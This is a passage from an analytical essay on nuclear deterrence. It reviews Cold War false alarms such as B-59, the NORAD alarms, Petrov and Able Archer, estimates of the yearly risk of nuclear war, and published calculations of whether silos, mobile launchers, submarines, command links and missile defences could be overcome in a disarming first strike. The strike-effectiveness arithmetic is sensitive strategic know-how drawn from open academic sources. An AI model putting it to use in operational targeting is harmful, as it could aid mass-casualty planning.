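The claim that neither side could ever have disarmed the other is, taken literally, false for the years of the American nuclear monopoly, when the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. It is unproven for 1961. An American strike that year might have destroyed nearly all the Soviet weapons that could reach the United States, or it might have left enough to kill millions of Americans, and the people who studied the question most closely could not tell which. The claim holds for the 1970s and 1980s, even after allowing for the U.S. Navy's success against Soviet submarines.

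Windows of vulnerability therefore opened despite slow progress, and Soviet forces were exposed to some degree for about two decades, partly because the Soviet Union itself was slow to build protected missiles. But slow progress made the opportunities uncertain. In 1961 the United States had just learned how few missiles it faced but did not yet have a reliable missile force to attack them. Two years later it had far more missiles, but the Net Evaluation Subcommittee judged that the opportunity had passed. A country that advanced much faster than its rival could have the intelligence and the weapons at the same time, while the rival's force was still small.

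## False alarms, crises and estimates of luck

Deliberate restraint cannot prevent a war that begins by mistake. Warning systems have falsely reported attacks several times, and at least one submarine captain seems to have wrongly believed that a war had started. The more peace depended on chance in these incidents, the less it can be attributed to secure forces or slow military innovation.

### Shrinking warning times

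Bombers gave hours of warning, and a government unsure whether it was under attack could send up its own bombers and later recall them. Missiles launched from the other side's territory arrive in about half an hour and can't be recalled.

*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, gives the American warning times. In the early 1960s, radars could give about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack. A later system watched for launches from submarines off the North American coast and gave three to seven minutes. Infrared satellites, which the United States was preparing to deploy at the end of the 1960s, could detect a missile's exhaust soon after launch. They increased the warning of a land-based attack to 25–30 minutes, so new technology restored some of the time lost to missiles. It could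 add much less warning of an attack from a submarine close to shore, because the missiles had only a short way to fly.

A president would not get all of this time, because officers first had to check the signal and contact the White House, and the order to fire then had to reach the crews. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, knew that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

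A missile in a vulnerable silo is useful for retaliation only if it launches before the enemy's warheads land. Short warning times therefore encouraged launch on warning. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, thought that American safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when war plans began to include an option to launch during an attack. Earlier procedures had put more weight on confirming that an attack was real. The pressure to fire was never absolute, because a president who lost every silo would still have had submarines at sea.

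### The submarine B-59

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island. Four Soviet diesel submarines were already on their way there, each with one nuclear torpedo. Extreme heat and equipment breakdowns worsened conditions on board, according to the National Security Archive (2012).

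On the night of 27 October, the Soviet submarine B-59 had to surface among American warships because its batteries were exhausted. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was on board and later described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, searchlights, more than 300 cannon shells, and destroyers cutting across the bow. When the captain, Valentin Savitsky, came up, he was half blinded and could not understand what was happening.

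The National Security Archive (2022) has reconstructed what followed, mainly from other officers' recollections. Savitsky thought the war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. He could not get below at once because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. By Arkhipov's account, the situation became clear after a couple of minutes.

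The evidence for the order is second-hand. Arkhipov's only known public account, from 1997, leaves out his own role and presents the dive as something the captain could have ordered. The officers who say Savitsky called for the torpedo were not on the tower to hear him, and the Russian records of the operation are still classified.

Nobody can say how Kennedy would have answered a nuclear attack on American ships. The danger arose because American crews used frightening methods to send a signal, and a tired captain misread it. Older technology also contributed, since a nuclear-powered submarine would not have had to surface to charge its batteries. Whether either country could retaliate after a first strike had little to do with the danger.

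### False alarms at NORAD

In 1960 an early-warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and triggered a missile attack warning, which officers quickly recognised as false. The alarm of 9 November 1979 was harder to dismiss. It began at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian headquarters that had started linking its warning systems into one network in 1972. NORAD's computers showed a large Soviet attack, and the same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon.

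Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war, without him on board. Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. Six minutes later, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and the crisis was over. The group's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that radars had detected nothing either, and that low tension between the two countries had made officers sceptical from the beginning.

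Software for simulating an attack had somehow got into the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Most accounts blame a technician who loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, an explanation the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

Accounts also disagree about the date of the best-known part of the story. Robert Gates, who worked on the White House staff and later ran the CIA, wrote that a military assistant woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other sensors showed no launches. The Archive's 2012 account places these calls in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980.

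A faulty 46-cent chip apparently caused the June alarm. NORAD's computers routinely sent messages reporting that "000" missiles had been launched, and the chip seems to have turned some of the zeros into twos. Bomber crews started their engines. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, warned Carter that an unrelated fault might cause another false alert, but he trusted the people reading the data to prevent anything irreversible.

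Reporters asked the Pentagon about a danger Brown had not addressed. Soviet officers might detect American forces going on alert and raise their own readiness, which would alarm the Americans. Schelling had modelled this spiral of fear twenty years earlier. An unnamed official told the reporters he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

### Petrov and Able Archer

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to advise his superiors whether the attack was real. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, puts the time available for checks at eight to 15 minutes.

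Petrov had no confirmation from radar, and bad weather prevented a visual check. He also doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Although he thought the chance of a real attack was about fifty-fifty, he reported a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken reflected sunlight for missile launches. Petrov was on duty that night only because he was covering for a sick colleague.

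*The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), published by the PIR Center, a Russian research organisation, disputes the popular claim that Petrov saved the world. It argues that he had no power to launch anything and that his superiors would have checked other sensors. It quotes a retired general, Vasily Lata, who said that the satellites were still being tested and were not yet part of the system for controlling Soviet forces. The article is openly hostile to Petrov's admirers, but it is probably right about the procedure. If the General Staff had believed the alarm, it would most likely have issued a preliminary command that made a later launch order possible. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, says the standard practice was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

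Petrov therefore removed a real danger, but he was not the last barrier to war. The Soviet Union could plan to wait for explosions before retaliating because by 1983 it had missiles and submarines that would survive them. This is the best example of how weapons that could survive an attack protected against accidental war as well as deliberate attack.

About six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which its headquarters rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots was then head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe. In *End of Tour Report Addendum*, Perroots (1989) recalled learning that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert, with one squadron in each regiment armed and ready to take off within 30 minutes. His commander asked whether American forces should raise their own readiness. Perroots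 advised him to wait because there was too little evidence.

In December he saw a report that another Soviet air force in the region had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known this in November. For a week, American intelligence had also failed to notice that Soviet aircraft had stopped flying. Ignorance may have helped keep the two sides from reacting to each other.

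In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Miles uses Warsaw Pact archives to argue that Soviet leaders never thought an attack was coming. Their intelligence services had watched similar exercises for years, and an East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The first Politburo meeting after the exercise dealt only with domestic business. Miles also found that RYaN, a Soviet project to detect signs of a surprise attack, was still an unfinished research programme, though other writers had blamed it for causing a panic. Its list of 292 indicators was not settled until 1986. In *When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks, 2021), he responded to the Perroots memorandum, arguing that its details about the aircraft did not prove that crews had loaded them for nuclear war.

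Both men may be largely right, since air force commanders can put squadrons on alert without the Politburo fearing an attack. The KGB's archives remain closed, but the available evidence suggests that the Soviet military took a real precaution and that the government was not close to striking first. Perroots was uncertain whether war had been possible.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews. Their computers classified the rocket as a combat missile, and its path resembled an American submarine-launched missile's. A single missile could plausibly have opened an attack, because a nuclear explosion high above the country might have blinded Russian radars before the main strike. A missile from a submarine in the Barents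 Sea could have arrived in about ten minutes. Within minutes the crews established that the rocket was flying away from Russia.

President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", the portable device that connects the president to his commanders, for the first time. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) gives conflicting accounts of how serious this was. A former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day, finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase episode afterwards, and rates the danger at three out of ten. Russia's war in Chechnya was going badly, and a reminder of the country's nuclear power was politically useful. The officers who ran the warning system also wanted to show their worth, because another branch of the armed forces was trying to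 take over the system.

### Safeguards or luck

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, regards the American false alarms as "normal accidents", failures to be expected from time to time in any very complex system. According to the National Security Archive, he criticises official confidence because nervous officers might have launched bombers or done something worse if the same faults had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. He also argues that officials who blamed a chip or a tape could avoid asking whether they had designed the command system badly.

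Benoît Pelopidas argued in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that some nuclear crises ended well because of things nobody controlled, and that people who credit every peaceful ending to good management become overconfident.

The usual reply, essentially Brown's, is that the safeguards include people and independent sensors, and that they worked. This is a good answer for the NORAD alarms, because the satellites and radars did not depend on the faulty computer. It is less convincing for Petrov, who lacked a second source and relied partly on instinct. It hardly works for B-59, where the senior officer on board was a safeguard of a kind but the blocked stairway was unplanned.

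Safeguards that work in quiet times may fail in a crisis. Officers in 1979 and 1995 had no particular reason to expect an attack, but officers during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 would have been much more willing to believe a false report. Some false warnings involving NORAD did occur during that crisis, and they remained almost unknown for many years.

A run of good outcomes does not show that each incident was safe. If five independent incidents had each carried a 45 per cent chance of war, all five would still have ended peacefully about one time in twenty.

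### Estimates of the yearly risk

Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, tried to turn such judgements into a yearly figure in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He counted three events in 50 years that could have started a crisis like the Cuban one. One of them did, which gives about a 2 per cent chance of such a crisis each year. He then assumed a 10 to 50 per cent chance that the crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for the chance that this would grow into full-scale war. Multiplying these gives a yearly risk of between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent. The estimate covers only one route to war, and its most important numbers are guesses.

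Surveys of specialists tend to give higher figures, partly because they cover more kinds of attack. In a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar, the median answer was a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, or about 2.2 per cent a year. The figure includes terrorism and attacks by small nuclear powers, so it is not an estimate of the risk of war between the superpowers. Estimates from the two sources span a factor of about a hundred, and neither method has a record of successful predictions.

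### What 77 years of survival can show

Two or more rivals have had nuclear weapons since the first Soviet test in 1949, and 77 years without a nuclear war do not by themselves prove that the risk is small. If the chance of nuclear war is r in every year, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years is (1 − r)⁷⁷.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 77 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 68% |
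| 1% | 46% |
| 3% | 10% |
| 5% | 2% |

The peace is fairly good evidence against a constant annual risk of 5 per cent, but it does little to distinguish between smaller ones. Someone who began by thinking 0.1 and 1 per cent equally likely should now favour the lower figure by only two to one. The difference matters because, over the next century, an annual risk of 0.1 per cent would mean a 10 per cent chance of war, while 1 per cent would mean a 63 per cent chance.

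The risk was not constant, either. If the Cuban missile crisis carried a one-in-three chance of war and every other year a 0.1 per cent chance, the world would have had a 62 per cent chance of avoiding war throughout, higher than at a steady risk of 1 per cent a year. The absence of war therefore does not rule out that the crisis was extremely dangerous.

A further bias arises if a nuclear war would leave nobody able to study the past. If 1,000 histories each carried a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of such a war and another 1,000 carried a 3 per cent risk, about 926 of the first group and 96 of the second would still have historians after 77 years. All of those historians would find an unbroken peace. On one view, they can learn nothing from it, because anyone able to ask the question was bound to find the same answer. On another, the peace is still evidence of low risk, because 91 per cent of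 the surviving histories belong to the safer group. Philosophers have not settled which view is correct. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), showed how this selection effect can make people underestimate the risk of disasters that would have wiped out the observers.

The bias is probably only partial, because many possible nuclear wars would leave survivors who could record them. It affects near misses much less, since people survive to describe them. But near misses are hard to count for other reasons. The submarine officers kept the B-59 incident secret for more than thirty years, and Able Archer has been counted as a near miss but may not have been one.

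### Time to correct mistakes

A slow pace of innovation could give governments more years between one new weapon and the next to find faults and add checks, although it could not give Petrov or Brzezinski more minutes to judge an alarm. Satellites, for example, gave the United States a second source of warning beside its radars. NORAD launched fighters during the November 1979 alarm but not in June 1980, which suggests that it had learned something in seven months. New warning systems also seem especially prone to error. The Greenland radar was new when it registered the moon as an attack, and the Soviet satellites had entered service only the year before sunlight set off their false alarm. If weapons and sensors changed much faster, crews would more often depend on equipment that nobody had used for long.

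The same incidents give reasons for doubt. NORAD had been running its linked system for seven years when the simulated attack appeared on its screens, so time alone had not exposed the weakness. Petrov distrusted his satellites partly because they were new, and a crew whose satellites had worked reliably for ten years might have believed the warning.

Researchers can examine only one history, in which weapons developed at one pace. Governments may have survived because they had time to correct their mistakes, in which case a much faster pace would remove part of their protection. But if they survived mainly by chance, the old pace was already dangerous, and researchers cannot calculate from the record how much worse a faster one would be.

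## Calculations of whether an attack could remove a rival's retaliation

The result of a deliberate disarming strike depends on things analysts can count or estimate, such as the number of targets and the accuracy of the warheads, whereas the chance of an accidental war is mostly guesswork. An attacker could prevent retaliation by destroying the rival's weapons, cutting the links that carry the order to fire, or shooting down the missiles the rival still manages to launch. Researchers outside government have published calculations on all three methods, using assumptions where the figures are secret.

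### Missile silos

A silo stays where it is, so the attacker's problem is to land a warhead close enough. The lethal radius (LR) is the distance within which the explosion would wreck the silo. The circular error probable (CEP) measures the aiming error: half of all warheads land closer to the target than this distance, and half land farther away. If the misses scatter around the target in the usual bell-curve pattern, one warhead destroys the silo with a probability of

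1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

When a warhead's lethal radius equals its error, the chance of destroying the target is 50 per cent. Halving the error doubles the ratio of radius to error. The formula squares this ratio in the exponent, so the chance rises to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent. A larger explosion helps less than better accuracy, because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of explosive power. To match the effect of halving the error, the attacker would need a bomb eight times as powerful.

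Better accuracy could also make an attack kill fewer people. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) calculate in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that a tenfold improvement in accuracy would let an attacker use warheads with a thousandth of the yield. An attack on American silos that might kill one to seven million people with current warheads would then kill 10,000 to 40,000. They worry that this would make such an attack more plausible. However, a full disarming strike would still need large bombs for airfields and buried command posts, and would kill several million people.

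Most of the recent argument about silos started with Lieber and Press. According to their brief for the Belfer Center, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. By the formula, assuming the missiles work, the ratio of lethal radius to aiming error rose fivefold, from a little over a third to nearly two. This turned a weapon suited to destroying cities into one that could threaten silos.

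Missiles do fail. If 80 per cent work, and each of those has the 94 per cent chance of destroying its target, then each warhead has a 75 per cent chance overall. An attack on 200 silos would leave about 50 intact with one warhead per silo, about 12 with two, and about 3 with three, which would take 600 warheads. This assumes that warheads succeed or fail independently. In practice, the first explosion at a silo might wreck the next warhead on its way in, but an attacker that could see which missiles had failed and quickly send replacements would do better.

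Lieber and Press (2006), in *The End of MAD?*, used a simple model of this kind to argue that the United States was on the verge of being able to disarm both Russia and China. *Speaking of nuclear primacy*, a response from the same year, pointed out that their claim covered every Russian strategic launcher. Safranchuk (2006) recorded complaints in Russia that the decay of the country's arsenal and warning system had been exaggerated. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, Lieber and Press (2016) called Russia the hardest case for their argument. They had applied the same models that Cold War analysts had used to show that neither superpower could disarm the other, and got the opposite result. They also conceded that many countries could make their forces much more survivable, given enough time and motivation.

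That concession is important because the model describes a surprise attack. A surprise attack in peacetime is the best case for an attacker, since it may catch mobile launchers in their garages and submarines in port. Glaser and Fetter (2016) consider this scenario implausible and estimate only the results of attacks during a severe crisis or a conventional war, when the victim would have had time to disperse its forces.

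The silos might also be empty when the warheads arrive, because the United States keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles once both satellites and radars have confirmed an attack. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that the president would have to decide at least nine minutes before the first warheads landed. After radar confirmation, this would leave up to 14 minutes for a decision if the attack used ordinary ballistic warheads, but about two minutes if it used hypersonic glide vehicles, which fly low enough to stay out of the radars' view for longer. An attacker therefore can't count on destroying the missiles, but a country that relies on launching them early has to accept the risk of acting on a false alarm.

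### Why a few weapons survive

A strike with an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 300 targets would leave three survivors on average. It would have only about a 5 per cent chance of leaving none, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The table gives the chance that nothing survives for other cases.

| Number of targets | 90% chance against each | 99% chance against each | 99.9% chance against each |
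|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | Almost nil | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | Almost nil | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | Almost nil | Almost nil | 37% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 300 targets, an attacker could afford only about one failure in 5,800.

Glaser and Fetter's figures for China show that building more silos is a crude but effective defence against accurate warheads. In 2016 China had about 20 long-range missiles in silos. If American intelligence had located them all, they thought, a first strike would have had a 55 to 95 per cent chance of destroying every one. This implies a chance of roughly 97 to 99.7 per cent of destroying each silo. An attack of the same quality on 300 silos would leave between one and nine intact on average. *The Standstill Conundrum* notes that by 2021 it was clear that China was digging many more silos.

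The table assumes that each target's survival is independent of the others', but real failures often have a shared cause. The attacker may have underestimated how strong the silos are, or every guidance computer may contain the same faulty line of code. Shared failures make a perfect strike more likely than the table suggests, but they also mean that many more weapons survive an imperfect one. Suppose that an attack on 300 targets destroys all of them nine times in ten, but that one time in ten a hidden fault gives each target a 10 per cent chance of surviving. The average success rate is still 99 per cent and the average number of survivors is still three, but the chance of destroying every target rises from 5 to 90 per cent. In the remaining 10 per cent of cases, about 30 weapons survive.

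A government would also have no good way to measure the chance of a hidden fault. It can test missiles one or two at a time over an ocean range, but it can't rehearse launching hundreds against an enemy that is trying to stop them. Fetter and Sankaran give a small example from the 1991 Gulf War, when incoming Iraqi missiles broke up in flight and confused the American Patriot defence system. Engineers had to make eleven changes to its software before it could deal with them. They had time because Iraq kept firing for weeks, but an attacker in a disarming strike could not expect to have that long to fix a fault.

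### Mobile launchers

In the same war, American aircraft flew about 1,000 sorties over six weeks to look for Iraq's 30 or so mobile missile launchers. According to Glaser and Fetter, the aircraft had no confirmed kills, and Iraq fired 88 missiles. China is much larger than Iraq and has far better air defences. But its DF-31A missile is easier to spot than an Iraqi Scud, because it is ten times heavier and travels with a convoy of support vehicles. An attacker using nuclear warheads also wouldn't need to locate the launcher as precisely.

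An attacker has to find each launcher, tell it apart from other vehicles, know where it will be when the warheads arrive, and destroy it. If each of these steps works 90 per cent of the time, the attack destroys about two thirds of the launchers. Destroying 99 out of 100 requires each step to work about 99.7 per cent of the time.

Finding them is becoming cheaper. Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that land areas have both about 30 per cent of the time. Radar works at night and through cloud, but it used to cost too much. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office priced a system of 21 radar satellites at between $66 billion and $95 billion over 20 years, and it could have imaged a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Commercial radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million each. They are far less powerful, but Fetter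 and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of them could keep the Earth's whole surface under watch.

Recognising a launcher in all these images is harder. Software that mistook one ordinary vehicle in 10,000 for a launcher could produce about 100 false targets for each real one. In a US Air Force test reported in 2021, a program for recognising missiles was right about 25 per cent of the time when the viewing angle changed, though its confidence scores implied 90 per cent accuracy. Image recognition has improved enormously since, so that figure is out of date. A more lasting difficulty is that the owner decides what a launcher looks like. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile that would fit inside a vehicle outwardly identical to a common lorry, hundreds of thousands of which were on Soviet roads. An owner can also set up hundreds of decoy radio transmitters for every real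 one.

Even a launcher the attacker can see may drive away before it is hit, because long-range missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive. One warhead is enough to destroy a parked launcher. If the launcher is moving along a single road, the attacker would need from a few to a dozen warheads to cover the stretch the launcher could reach. If the driver has a choice of roads, the number rises to several dozen. At a dozen each, 100 moving launchers would require 1,200 warheads, most of the 1,550 that the New START treaty allowed the United States to deploy. Updating the warheads' targets in flight would greatly reduce the number needed, but the United States has avoided fitting its nuclear missiles with receivers because an enemy might interfere with the signals.

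Glaser and Fetter concluded that China's mobile missiles would probably survive if their crews left base early in a crisis, kept out of sight and could launch from unprepared ground. These conditions were demanding, since in peacetime China reportedly kept the missiles in garrison and stored the warheads separately, and American intelligence could have watched for the warheads being moved. The force's survival thus depended on how soon a Chinese leader would dare to disperse it, a step that might have looked like preparation for an attack.

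### China's years of doubtful retaliation

The United States probably could have destroyed most of China's intercontinental force for many years. The intercontinental missiles China deployed from 1981 were in fixed silos, and it did not deploy a road-mobile one until 2006. Glaser and Fetter describe the American ability to disarm China around the turn of the century as highly effective, although nobody had built it for that purpose. They cite RAND estimates that 6 to 15 Chinese warheads would have survived an American strike in 2003, depending on how alert China's forces were. For 2017, the range was 15 to 72.

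Wu's *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) modeled attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010, and also found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured in each case. Wu's earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, described this as a strategy in which China can deter an attack without being sure it could retaliate, provided that any attacker has enough doubt about escaping retaliation.

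This fits poorly with the timing argument. China faced a more capable rival for about a quarter of a century and was slow to respond, yet the rival did not attack. If Wu is right, a few missiles that an attacker might have missed were enough to deter it. But the two countries had no crisis in those years comparable to Berlin or Cuba, so this deterrent was never tested on an American president who badly wanted to strike. China also had shorter-range missiles, many of them mobile, that could hit Japan, Taiwan and Guam.

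### Submarines

Submarines have far more room to hide in the ocean than launchers have on roads. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres and still have Russia within range. They ask what it would take to search this area with a very good future sensor that could detect a submarine five kilometres away by measuring tiny disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field.

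One such sensor covers about 80 square kilometres, so watching the entire area continuously would take nearly four million of them. Drones could search it in strips instead. An aircraft flying at 120 kilometres an hour would cover about 29,000 square kilometres a day, so 10,000 aircraft flying without a break could search everything once a day. Underwater vehicles would move at a tenth of that speed, so the same search would take 100,000 of them. Fetter and Sankaran compare these numbers with the total number of airliners in the air and ships at sea at any moment. The results would also go out of date quickly, because a submarine moving at a quiet five knots could be anywhere within about 220 kilometres of where it was found the day before.

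A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive has only ten times the range. At present, magnetic sensors can detect a well-protected submarine from a few hundred metres. The theoretical limit may be about ten kilometres, but at that range the sensor would have to pick out a signal far weaker than the natural variation in the Earth's magnetic field. A submarine could also release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys.

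Satellite radar also has trouble detecting submarines. Fetter and Sankaran use Tom Stefanick's 1987 study of anti-submarine warfare to estimate that a fast submarine near the surface raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres. A radar satellite might detect these waves if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine travelling at five knots at a depth of 100 metres would leave no detectable waves.

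These figures apply to quiet submarines in open water. Glaser and Fetter thought China's Jin-class submarines of 2016 were highly vulnerable because they were reportedly as noisy as Soviet boats of the 1970s. The Jin-class boats also had to pass through straits and travel for nearly two weeks to get within range of the mainland United States. Placing a chain of sensors across a strait is much more practical than searching the Pacific. China could avoid the problem by building longer-range missiles and keeping its submarines in nearby waters that its own navy controls, as the Soviet Union did.

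The argument about whether technology has weakened deterrence often depends on how vulnerable these submarines are. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Snyder and Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had offered no technically valid reason to think American submarines were becoming vulnerable. Carr and MacDonald, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agreed that many technologies were improving but wanted much stronger evidence that this amounted to a new era. Lieber and Press's best historical evidence is the American success in trailing Soviet submarines. That success shows that no type of weapon is inherently safe, but not that modern American submarines are in similar danger. Given the search figures, the critics have the stronger case on this point.

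### Command links

An attacker might target a rival's command network instead of its weapons, because surviving weapons do no harm if nobody orders them to fire. The network contains fewer targets than the arsenal, and even a deep bunker depends on entrances, air shafts, cables and power lines near the surface.

The benefit of cutting a rival's communications depends on how long the outage lasts. Half an hour might be enough against missiles in silos, because the attacker's warheads would arrive before the rival could launch them. Submarines can wait for weeks, which gives what remains of the government time to find another way to contact them. An attacker who relied on cutting communications would also leave the weapons intact, and would face all of them if the attempt failed.

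Glaser and Fetter describe several ways to protect a government's ability to order retaliation. It can move its leaders around and give them several independent means of communication. It can let lower-ranking commanders fire on their own authority, which makes killing the leader less useful but an unauthorised launch more likely. Or it can launch on warning of an attack, at the risk of responding to a false alarm. Britain's letters of last resort and Russia's Perimeter system also guard against the loss of leaders. In 2016, Glaser and Fetter found little public evidence of which methods China had chosen, but thought all were within its reach.

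Newer satellites should make communications harder to cut. The United States has relied on a few large satellites in high orbits for its most important military messages. By April 2024, SpaceX had more than 5,800 working Starlink communication satellites in low orbit. Fetter and Sankaran point out that with 30,000, about two dozen would be well above the horizon from any place on Earth, and an attacker would have to destroy satellites faster than new launches could replace them.

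Cyber attack looks like a cheaper way to disable a network, and even the most closely guarded systems have had serious flaws. In the 1990s the US Department of Defense found an electronic back door through which an outsider could have sent launch orders to its submarines. But an attacker can't test a cyber weapon on an enemy's nuclear command without risking discovery, and a routine software update might disable the weapon without the attacker's knowledge. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it knocked out modems that connected users to the ViaSat satellite network, but Ukrainian forces went on fighting effectively. None of the more than 100 later attacks on satellite systems in that war was as sophisticated. Fetter and Sankaran infer that such weapons may work only once, against a victim who isn't expecting them. They doubt that a government would launch a first strike because it had cyber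 weapons, but think one that had already decided to attack might use them to improve its chances.

Fear of such an attack may be more dangerous than the attack itself. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) warn that non-nuclear means of paralysing or limiting a second strike could give governments a reason to strike first. A government that finds an intruder in its command network cannot easily tell spying from preparation for war, and it may respond by loosening control over its weapons.

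### Missile defence

A long-range missile burns its engines for three to five minutes, coasts through space for most of its flight, and then re-enters the atmosphere. Defences that intercept missiles during re-entry, such as Patriot, protect only small areas, so a system meant to protect a whole country has to stop missiles earlier.

The existing American missile defence system attacks warheads in space, during the midcourse phase of their flight. The government built it to stop a few missiles from North Korea or Iran. Glaser and Fetter counted 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California. If the system fired four at each warhead, it could engage eleven. If each interceptor had a 30 per cent chance of hitting, about a quarter of those warheads would still get through.

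This calculation leaves out decoys. There is no air in space to slow down a light object, so a balloon flies alongside a warhead at the same speed. The attacker can also disguise the warhead as a decoy, or attack the radars used to tell the two apart. A one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometres would disturb a region about 440 kilometres across, which radar would have trouble penetrating. Interceptors are very likely to fail together, because a decoy that fools the first one will probably fool the next three. Glide vehicles avoid midcourse interceptors altogether, because they fly at 40 to 50 kilometres and those interceptors cannot work below about 100.

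A thin defence that would be useless against a whole arsenal might still stop what was left of one after a first strike, which is why the LessWrong essay gave better odds to a first strike combined with defences. Glaser and Fetter calculated the effect of this combination on China's forces as of 2016. They assumed that the American strike destroyed the silos but missed all 25 mobile missiles. With 80 per cent reliability, China could launch 20 of these. Two interceptors fired at each warhead, each with a 30 per cent chance of hitting it, would stop about half, and ten warheads would reach the United States. If China used decoys and attacked the radars, nearly all 20 would arrive.

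Hitting a missile while its engines are still burning avoids most decoys, because the missile has not released them yet, but it is hard to reach the missile in time. Fetter and Sankaran say that nobody has proposed a workable way to do this against missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China. President Trump's Golden Dome programme, a national missile shield announced in 2025, includes plans to try it with interceptors in orbit.

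A rough calculation gives the number of interceptors such a system would need. An interceptor that travels at four kilometres a second and starts one minute after a missile's launch can reach about 480 kilometres before the missile burns out, if the missile burns for three minutes. That range covers 0.14 per cent of the Earth's surface. Because satellites in low orbit can't hover over an enemy's missile fields, about 700 interceptors would have to circle the Earth to keep one within range. For a missile that burns for five minutes, the number falls to about 180. Choosing orbits that pass more often over the launch sites would reduce both figures, while misses and the interceptors' altitude would raise them. Stopping 20 fast-burning missiles launched together from one area would require about 14,000 interceptors in orbit.

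Each extra missile in that area requires the defender to add another 700 interceptors. The attacker therefore has the cost advantage unless an interceptor costs less than one seven-hundredth as much as a missile. If a missile and its silo cost $100 million, an interceptor would have to cost less than about $140,000, including its launch. A Starlink satellite costs about $250,000 to build, and it has no rocket able to catch a missile. The comparison is still unfavourable to the defender, but less so than before, because the price of lifting a kilogram into orbit has fallen from about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle to about $1,500 on a large modern rocket. Orbital defences are now limited more by price than by physics, and the case against them could weaken if AI greatly reduced the cost of building sensors and interceptors.

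### Two cities or twenty

These calculations cannot show how many surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that real political leaders would see any decision that brought one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as "a catastrophic blunder". By this standard, a single surviving submarine is a complete deterrent, and every attack described so far fails.

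Robert McNamara, secretary of defense for most of the 1960s, used a far higher figure. He defined "assured destruction" as the ability to kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of its industry, which planners thought would take 200 one-megaton warheads. He chose that level largely because more warheads would have added little further damage, not because he had studied what Soviet leaders would tolerate. His planners also left out fires, which, if included, would mean that about 40 such warheads could kill a fifth of the American population.

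Glaser and Fetter argue that Bundy and the supporters of damage limitation are answering different questions. Bundy considers a leader at peace, for whom almost no prize is worth the risk of losing a city. Damage limitation becomes relevant when a leader in a terrible crisis thinks the enemy may be about to launch anyway. That leader must choose between waiting, and possibly suffering a first strike, and striking first, and certainly suffering a weakened retaliation.

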